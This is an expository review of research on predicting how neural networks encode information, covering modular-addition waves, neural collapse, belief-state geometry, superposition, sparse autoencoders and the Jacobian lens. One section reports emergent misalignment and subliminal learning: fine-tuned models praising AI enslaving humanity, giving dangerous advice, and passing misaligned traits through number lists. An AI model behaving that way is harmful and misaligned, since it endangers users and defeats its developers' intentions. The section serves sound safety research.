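Someone might predict that a network will place numbers on circles without predicting which circles. For the network that adds modulo 113, nobody could predict the five frequencies without knowing the random choices made in training. The numbers enter as arbitrary symbols, so doubling every number modulo 113 relabels the symbols without changing the task. The sum 60 + 70 = 17 becomes 7 + 27 = 34, which is still correct. But a network that uses frequency 14 under the new labels uses frequency 28 under the old ones. Because 113 is prime, other multipliers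 can turn 14 into any other frequency. The architecture, objective and learning rule therefore cannot make 14 more likely than 15. The choice must come from the random starting values and the random selection of training pairs, which is why Nanda and colleagues got different frequencies when they retrained.

A theory could still predict the circles. Several teams have derived general properties of encodings like this one, but most started from something other researchers had already seen in trained networks.

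### Networks simple enough to solve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks, which only multiply inputs by weights and add the results. They assumed uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate and small starting weights. Under these assumptions, the data affect training only through a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition splits this table into separate patterns called modes, each with a strength s.

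An example from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, shows what a mode is. A network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker ones separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. If u is the strength of a mode in the network, and u₀ is its starting value, then after time t

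u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

Here τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, and it sets the unit of time. For modes of strength 4 and 1 that both start at 0.01, the formula gives:

| Time, in units of τ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode of strength 4 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 3.53 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Mode of strength 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

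The network has half learned the strong mode at 0.75τ and the weak one at 2.30τ. At time τ, it has learned 88% of the strong mode and 7% of the weak one. Anyone who knows the correlations can therefore predict before training that this network will distinguish animals from plants well before it distinguishes canaries from salmon.

In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulated networks that learned 1,000 properties for each of 32 items. The predicted curves matched reasonably well for linear networks with random starting weights and for networks with nonlinear units. They warned that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

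The theory also predicts the encoding in the middle layer, but only "up to an arbitrary rotation". For example, one network might represent two items as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The items are equally far apart in both networks, but every activation has a different value. The theory therefore predicts which items the network represents similarly, but not what any particular neuron responds to.

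Even the similarities can be predicted from the recipe only if it sets small starting weights. When Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from large random weights, both learned the same outputs, but their encodings differed in which items were similar.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to language. It describes concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics, the directions along which those statistics vary most. However, the exact learning curves require a squared-error loss, and language models normally train with cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct word a high probability.

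### The last layer of a classifier

A second derivation concerns networks that sort images into classes. As Simon and colleagues recount, Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that by the end of training, the last layer before the scores maps all images of a class to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes are all equally far apart, a pattern called neural collapse. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues derived neural collapse from the training recipe, assuming cross-entropy loss and a little weight decay. They also assumed that the earlier layers could produce any activations in that last layer.

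The angles follow from a short calculation. Draw an arrow from the centre of all the points to the point for each of the C classes, and scale the arrows to length 1. The arrows add up to zero, and every two of them have the same angle θ between them. Squaring their sum gives

C + C(C − 1) cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

With three classes the angle is 120°, and with ten it is about 96°. Someone can predict the angle before training the network, without knowing what the classes are.

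The prediction gives limited information about the encoding, because the arrangement is the same for ten kinds of animal as for ten handwritten digits. If the collapse is complete, the last activations for cats are no closer to those for dogs than to those for trucks. The earlier layers have to distinguish photographs of cats from the others, and a theory that lets the last activations take any values doesn't explain how they do it.

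### Why modular addition produces waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why networks that add modulo a prime number p use waves when other methods would also give the right answers. Their explanation relies on a network's margin. For each pair of inputs, they took the score for the right answer minus the highest score for a wrong answer, and the margin is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. Enlarging the weights can be enough to increase the margin, so they compared networks whose weights have the same overall size.

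An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues links margins to training. If the objective is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the weights, the margin of the networks that minimize it approaches the largest possible value as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Morwani and colleagues could therefore use algebra to find the weights that give the largest margin, instead of analysing the training process.

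They assumed a network with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) units, each of which squares its input. Training uses every pair of numbers, and the penalty measures the size of the weights in a way that makes the proof work. They proved that in any network with the largest margin, each unit that does anything has weights of the form

- λ cos(2πka/p + α) for the first number, a;
- λ cos(2πkb/p + β) for the second number, b;
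- λ cos(2πkc/p + α + β) for each candidate answer, c.

Here λ sets the size of the weights, and α and β shift the waves. Each unit uses a single frequency k, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit. Squaring the sum of two waves also gives the product that the circle method requires, because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy.

Morwani and colleagues' experiments with modulus 71 agreed closely with the theorem. Networks trained by gradient descent approached the predicted margin, and almost every unit used just one frequency. When the researchers used a more common penalty and units that replace negative numbers with zero, the strongest frequency accounted for only about 90% of the strength of a typical unit's weights. They also constructed weights that give the right answer for every pair without relying on a few frequencies, but those weights have a smaller margin.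 So the task allows other encodings, and the preference for large margins explains why training doesn't produce them.

The theorem does not fully cover the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, which has an attention layer and was not trained on every pair. That network also relies on only five frequencies, whereas a network of the kind in the theorem would use all 56. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain what Nanda and colleagues had already found, and it is much easier to prove that waves are best after someone has observed them.

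### A geometry predicted before anyone looked

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues first calculated what the activations of a small transformer should look like, then trained the transformer to test the prediction.

Shai and colleagues generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states according to fixed probabilities and produce a symbol at each move. One of their examples repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts reading in the middle doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is. The observer can at best keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. They call this set of probabilities a belief state.

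| Digits seen so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For example, a 1 is twice as likely to come from the fixed 1 as from the random digit, so after seeing a 1 the observer assigns a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state.

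The prediction was that a transformer trained to guess the next symbol would hold these points in its residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process, used linear regression to look for a plane in the space of its 64 activations that matched the belief states, and found the fractal there. The match improved during training, and it held up when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

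Another result is harder to explain by the training objective alone. In the table, an observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen 1, 0 make the same guess about the next digit, but they will draw different conclusions once they see that digit. A network that stored only its guess about the next digit would lose this difference. Shai and colleagues tested a process with 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same guess. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations, compared with 31% for distances between guesses about the next digit.

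The theory did not predict that the geometry for the process with 36 belief states would appear only when the team combined the activations of all layers. It also didn't guarantee that a linear regression would work, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues had to find out by experiment that gradient descent produced a linear representation.

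The method also depends on knowing the process that generates the data. The processes Shai and colleagues used had three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three symbols. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English, and the researchers expect there would be too many for a language model to represent them all separately. They suggest that the model would have to compress its belief states, but leave open how it would do so.

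### Circles from word counts

Predictions about real language have come from word embeddings, which assign a list of numbers to each word based on which words appear near one another. In 2025, Karkada and colleagues showed that programs such as word2vec learn the strongest patterns in a table of associations between words. The entry for words i and j is

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words, and Pᵢⱼ is how often they occur near each other. If each word makes up 1% of a text, they would occur together with a frequency of 0.0001 by chance. If the actual frequency is 0.0003, then M is 0.0002/0.0002 = 1. If they occur together only as often as expected by chance, M is 0.

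Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, used this result to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle, as other researchers had found. They assumed that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. A made-up table for the four seasons shows why this leads to a circle:

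| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The patterns in a table are lists of numbers that keep their shape when multiplied by it, and a pattern's strength is how much the table scales it. The list (1, 0, −1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), so its strength is 0.9. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same strength, while the alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1) has a strength of only 0.3. A fourth list, with four equal numbers, does not distinguish the seasons. An embedding that uses the two lists with strength 0.9 as coordinates places the seasons on a circle in the right order, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), apart from an overall scale.

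For the twelve months, the lists are cosines and sines. Waves that repeat more often in a year are weaker and add ripples to the circle. For historical years, which do not repeat, the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues derived formulas for these shapes, which agreed well with both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. For places, such as US states, they had to calculate the patterns numerically, and the match was more qualitative. They also derived new predictions, including how accurately a linear readout can recover a year from a given number of embedding components, and confirmed them in word embeddings.

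They then removed all the associations between months, the apparent reason for the circle, from the table, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. So the circle reflects how people write about the seasons in general, and a developer who deleted every sentence mentioning two months would probably not remove it.

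This is perhaps the best case of predicting an encoding from the recipe, because counting words requires no training. However, the proofs apply to word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues do not yet have a theory of how language models adapt representations to context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and when a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that most derivations of this kind describe a fixed geometry in simplified models, and studies how the geometry changes across the layers of real models.

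Shape is also only one part of an encoding. The word counts don't show whether or how a model uses the circle to answer "What is five months after November?"

### Two results that surprised researchers

Researchers have been much less successful at predicting the side effects of changing a large language model's training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. None of the examples discussed people, politics or AI.

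The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised the idea of AI enslaving humanity and gave dangerous advice. On selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways its developers did not want. The original model gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The training answers contained the same flaws, but the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned.

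*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The survey is more convincing than a remark made afterwards, because many people find a result obvious once they have heard it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside the model. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Several entries, which they called misaligned persona features, had become more active after fine-tuning. The most important of these responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original model give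 misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model give fewer of them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

On this account, the model already had a way of representing such characters, and training on insecure code made that representation more active. This explains why a narrow change had such broad effects. It also helps to explain the control experiment, because a teacher who writes flawed code for a class is not behaving like a villain. Someone who already knew about the feature might have predicted the result, but finding the feature required analyzing the trained model.

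Emergent misalignment is a less direct test than the addition network of whether the recipe predicts the encoding. Betley and colleagues knew everything about their own 6,000 examples, but as outsiders they had neither GPT-4o's weights nor its original training data. The experts were also predicting behaviour, which a person could get right while being wrong about the encoding. Still, nobody has shown how to derive a feature for dubious characters, or its link to insecure code, from OpenAI's full recipe.

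*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, reports that a model can pick up another model's traits by training on numbers the other model generated. The team instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The team removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of questions, compared with none for the original model.

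A toy network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0, shows how this can happen. Its preference for owls equals w₁, and the number it outputs equals w₁ + w₂. Raising w₁ to 1 creates a teacher that prefers owls and outputs 1. A student with the original weights is then trained to output 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until each is 0.5, so the student acquires half the teacher's preference for owls from training on a number. If the student's output equalled w₂ − w₁ instead, the same training would lower w₁ to −0.5, making the student's preference for owls negative.

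Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a student and a teacher start with the same weights, and the teacher has taken one small training step, then a small step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs, cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's. In their experiments, the effect usually disappeared when the teacher and the student were different models. The starting weights are therefore part of the recipe. A person could read all 10,000 lists of numbers and still not know how training on them would change a model, because the effect depends on the model.

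Such transfer is surprising, but a short proof now explains why it is possible. However, the proof does not identify which weights hold the preference for owls, or predict that a student will reach 60% rather than 20%.

### Complexity and aggregates

The successful derivations support the view of Simon and colleagues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Researchers explained neural collapse and the circle of months without having to uncover a hidden ingredient. Each team made its problem tractable by leaving out some of the complexity, for example by removing the nonlinear units, training on every possible pair or generating the data from a process with a few states. A large language model has all the complexity they left out, and access to every number does not remove it. For someone who wants to know how such a model encodes a fact, it may make little practical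 difference whether the obstacle is complexity or opacity. The distinction matters more for deciding what to do next, because overcoming complexity requires better simplifications rather than the better measurements that opacity would require.

Simon and colleagues propose a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would mostly describe aggregate statistics, not individual weights. Their best-known example is the neural scaling law, in which a model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. With an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold increase would reduce the loss by about 21%. These laws are remarkably regular, but researchers have to measure the exponents from trained models, and Simon and colleagues list predicting them in advance as an open problem. Even a correct prediction of the loss would not determine the encoding, since networks with very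 different encodings can have the same loss.

Theorists also tend to predict a network better when it has learned to encode less. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 200 units learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved. Theorists call the second kind of training "lazy", and they can calculate a lazy network's performance on new data quite accurately. But its internal activations hardly change during training, so it does not learn a new encoding.

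Simon and colleagues still see a need to look inside networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and concede that learning mechanics will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". They expect interpretability researchers to find phenomena that theorists then explain, as happened with the waves in modular addition. In return, theorists could work out when the assumptions of interpretability research hold. One such assumption is that networks represent features as directions among their activations. Shai and colleagues confirmed this in their transformers but could not derive it. Features also have no agreed mathematical definition yet, and Simon and colleagues regard finding one as another open problem.

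They answer the objection that large language models are too complicated for such a theory by admitting that it will take a long time and pointing to partial theories that are already useful. One lets developers choose a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. They hope that learning mechanics will eventually do for the study of networks what the theory of evolution does for biology.

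## What has been found about how networks encode information

Most successful derivations explained patterns that researchers had already seen in trained networks. Many such patterns have been found in activations, which are easier to study than weights because each set of activations comes from a known input.

### Features as directions

The best-supported finding about activations is that many features correspond to directions. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents "French" while (0.8, −0.6) represents "formal". A formal French sentence produces the sum of the two, (1.4, 0.2). A later step reads off how French the sentence is by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the French direction and adding the results, which gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1. For a French sentence that is only half as formal, the activations are (1, 0.5), and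 the calculation still gives 1.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two core claims of the linear representation hypothesis. A network represents several concepts together by adding the directions that stand for them, and it represents a concept more strongly by going further in the same direction. These claims apply to some concepts in the weak version of the hypothesis and to all concepts in the strong version.

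The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false for at least some networks. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to repeat a sequence. Some of these networks distinguished positions in the sequence by size instead of direction, much as 3.52 can hold the digits 3, 5 and 2 in a single number. Multiplying 3.52 by a constant cannot extract the 5. The weak version has much more support, because researchers have used linear methods to read many properties from activations and have changed models' behaviour by adding directions to activations.

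### Black and white, mine and yours

It can be hard to tell whether an encoding is linear. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which Black and White place discs and flip each other's. The network was given only the names of the squares played, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. To test whether it encoded the state of the board, the team trained probes, simple models that predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Linear probes were wrong about the contents of a square roughly 20% of the time, compared with only 1.7% for probes with an extra nonlinear layer, so the network seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

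Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the same kind of network encodes the board linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they trained linear probes to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), with about 99% accuracy. When they shifted the activations along a probe's direction to change a disc's owner, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

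The earlier linear probes failed because no weighted sum of "mine or yours" and whose turn it is can separate black discs from white ones. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black if m × t = 1. A linear probe computes am + ct + b, which would have to be positive for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative for the two white ones, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The probe's outputs for the two black cases add up to 2b, as do its outputs for the two white cases, so b would have to be both positive and negative.

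A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher tested for the wrong feature. "Mine" and "yours" suit the task better, since the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. The finding also does not depend on one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

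### More features than dimensions

Directions at right angles do not interfere with one another, but a layer with 1,000 activations can have only 1,000 such directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than that by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn to do this when each feature is rarely present.

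Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so every two directions are 120° apart. Reading the activations along each direction gives these results:

| Colours present | Activations | Red, green and blue readouts | After replacing negatives with zero |
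|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one colour present, the readout is perfect once the negative numbers are removed. With two, each colour halves the other's readout. With all three, they cancel, and the activations are the same as if no colour were present. If each colour is present independently 5% of the time, two or more occur together on only 0.7% of inputs, so the network gains a third feature with little interference. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together on 50% of inputs.

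Strengths can be ambiguous too. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that dark red, with red at strength 1/3, produces the same activations as salmon, with red at full strength and green and blue at 2/3 each. The ambiguity disappears if no more than two colours ever occur together.

Other arrangements need some correction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes five features that point to the corners of a pentagon. When two neighbouring features are present together, the readout for each is 1.31 instead of 1. When only one feature is present, each of its neighbours gives a false reading of 0.31. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every readout before it replaces negative numbers with zero, but this also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

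In a larger layer with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon, so thousands of features can share the layer if only a few are present at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which presents research from 2024, traces the idea to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements.

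How many features fit also depends on how later steps read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which a single activation equals the strength of one feature minus that of another. A unit that keeps only positive values can read the first feature, and a unit that reverses the sign before doing the same can read the second. These units recover both features almost perfectly if the two rarely occur together, while a purely linear readout misses at least half the variation in each.

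Neurons that respond to several unrelated things don't prove superposition, though researchers sometimes take them as proof. A network can also produce such neurons by rotating features that are at right angles to each other, as in the car program that stored the sum and difference of temperature and speed. Superposition requires that the features' directions overlap and that the network can still recover the features. It certainly occurs in the toy networks. It is also a good explanation for large models, but Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally right about them or just useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes superposition to architectures that place no constraints against it, so it is not inevitable.

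### What sparse autoencoders find and miss

If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, standard methods such as principal component analysis cannot list them all, because they find at most one direction per dimension. Sparse autoencoders can find more. One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns a list of activations a into strengths fᵢ, most of them zero. The other part, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as

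â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point and each d is a direction from the learned dictionary, with length 1. A common version of training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part of the training loss measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many entries. Researchers then look at which inputs activate an entry and name it. Many entries are much easier to name than single neurons.

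But the penalty can lead training to a dictionary that differs from the network's features. In the colour example, red and green together produce (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. An autoencoder that describes this as red plus green incurs a penalty of 2λ, while one that uses a spare entry for "yellow" incurs only λ. So if red and green occur together often enough, training will produce a yellow entry, even though the network computes with red and green. Sharkey and colleagues list such composition among several signs that sparsity is an imperfect stand-in for interpretability. Another is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one entry into several narrower ones.

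The rebuilt activations also leave out information that the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with ones rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Researchers can predict much of the size and direction of the errors from the original activations, so the dictionary is missing structure and not just random noise. A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but in the extreme case, with one entry for every example, it would explain nothing.

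The entries an autoencoder finds also depend on the text it is trained on. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally lacked good entries for a model's refusal of harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations had them. A list of entries also doesn't show how they are arranged, so it could include all the months without showing that they form a circle.

### Shapes that need several directions

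A circle needs two directions, and some encodings need more. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three medium-sized language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, add whole numbers below 100. They found that the models hold a number a roughly as

(a, cos(360°a/T), sin(360°a/T)), with a cosine and sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

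The first coordinate grows steadily while the others trace circles, so the numbers lie on a helix in nine dimensions, a shape like a coiled spring. For 37, the position on the T = 2 circle shows that the number is odd, and the position on the T = 10 circle shows that it ends in 7. Adding 25 moves the point on the T = 10 circle from 0.7 to 1.2 turns, which is the same position as 0.2, so the answer ends in 2. On the T = 100 circle, the point moves from 0.37 to 0.62 of a turn, and the first coordinate gives the answer's approximate size.

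A helix with nine dimensions can fit a lot of data, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the activations for a number with the corresponding point on the fitted helix. The models kept much of their ability to add, which they would not have done if they had been using something other than the helix. They appear to add by turning these circles, as the network with modulus 113 does, but nobody designed or trained them to do arithmetic in this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine exactly how the models' weights combine two helices into the helix for the sum.

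The helix contradicts an early form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each feature has a single direction. It is compatible with the later form, in which a feature may have several directions as long as the network adds them to everything else it represents.

### A shared format for words

Most of these findings concern one feature at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked instead for a format that many parts of a model share. Working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they calculated how a small change to a layer's activations affects the final scores for each token, at the current position and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get one direction per token, which represents a general readiness to produce that token at some point. They named the method the Jacobian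 lens, after the matrix of rates of change it uses.

The directions carry intermediate steps in reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" partway through the model's layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They also replaced the France direction with the one for "China" in four prompts that asked for the capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so four different computations used the same representation.

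This shared format accounts for a small part of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues typically found about 25 of these directions active at once, which together never explained more than 10% of the variation in a layer. But this small part matters for some tasks. The team split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens directions could describe and the rest. Swapping the first part, which typically contained 6% to 7% of the variation, moved the intended word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest with changes of the same size.

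A model can also hold the same information in more than one way. When the model read a Spanish passage and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French", it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The model could also break lines at the right width when the lens showed no character count, though the count appeared there when a question required it.

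Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, replicated the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He writes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that he is convinced models have such a space for intermediate results, but not of all the finer details. The lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can miss concepts without a one-token name. It worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere or uses different directions for them than for the words. Nanda also notes that the lens finds a model's variables, not the algorithms that compute them.

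### How much the weights hold

A neural network's algorithms are in its weights. Sparse autoencoders describe what goes into and comes out of a mechanism but not the mechanism itself, which Sharkey and colleagues regard as a basic limitation.

Researchers have measured how much information weights can store. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and added more strings until the models could memorise no more. The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. A symbol chosen at random from 2,048 carries 11 bits, so a string of 64 symbols contains 704 bits, and a model with a million weights can hold the equivalent of about 5,100 such strings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found about 2 bits per weight for facts in made-up biographies.

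These measurements show very little about the form in which a model stores information. A model could reach the same total by keeping each string in its own small group of weights or by spreading every string over all of them. One clue is that when Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight, so the models stored little in the extra digits.

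### Feed-forward layers as memories

Most of the weights in a standard transformer are in its feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each position in the text separately. Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work like a memory that a model searches by pattern. With r for the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, and ignoring constants, the output for activations x is

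r(k₁·x) v₁ + r(k₂·x) v₂ + r(k₃·x) v₃ + …

Each neuron has a key k, made of its incoming weights, and a value v, made of its outgoing weights. The product k·x measures how well the activations x match the key, and the layer adds the value to its output in proportion to the match.

Nanda's commentary in Dehaene and colleagues gives the example of a sentence about the basketball player Michael Jordan. If one direction represents the current word "Jordan" and another represents the previous word "Michael", a neuron could add the two strengths and subtract 1, giving 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the full name and 0 for either word alone. If the neuron's output is the sum of the directions for "basketball" and "Chicago", the layer adds both facts at the word "Jordan", before later words determine which one is relevant.

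Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 16 layers and about 65,000 such neurons. They picked 160 keys at random and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly. People who read the texts found at least one repeated pattern for every key, such as the same final word in the lower layers or a shared topic in the upper ones. They found 3.6 patterns per key on average, so a key didn't usually represent just one thing. The layers also combined many memories rather than retrieving just one. Hundreds of neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases a layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value.

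In 2023, Nanda and three colleagues tried to work out in detail how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. They traced the lookup to a few early feed-forward layers but could not explain it neuron by neuron. They suggested that there may be no simple intermediate steps to find, because an athlete's name is little help in predicting the sport. If so, the general mechanism is a distributed lookup table, and the remaining detail is the individual facts it stores.

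Feed-forward layers also compute new features, which is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues discuss a proof that, for certain sets of yes-or-no tasks, a network that computes all the answers needs wider layers than one that only stores them. The number of features that fit into a layer's activations therefore doesn't establish how many its weights can compute.

### Splitting the weights into parts

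Parameter decomposition tries to divide a network's weights by what they do. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) look for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

The network that stores three colours in two activations has six weights:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
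| First activation | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second activation | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Splitting the table by row gives one component for each activation. The two rows add up to the whole table, but green and blue each need both. Splitting the table by column gives three components, and each colour needs only one. The method therefore favours the columns, which correspond to the features, even though there are more columns than activations.

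Braun and colleagues recovered components like these in toy networks with superposition, and in small networks that spread a computation over several layers. But their method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) proposed a more robust version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It divides each table of weights into components that each have one input direction and one output direction, and learns to predict which components matter for a given input. During training, it weakens the supposedly unimportant components by random amounts and checks that the network's output hardly changes, since weakening an irrelevant component by any amount should make no difference.

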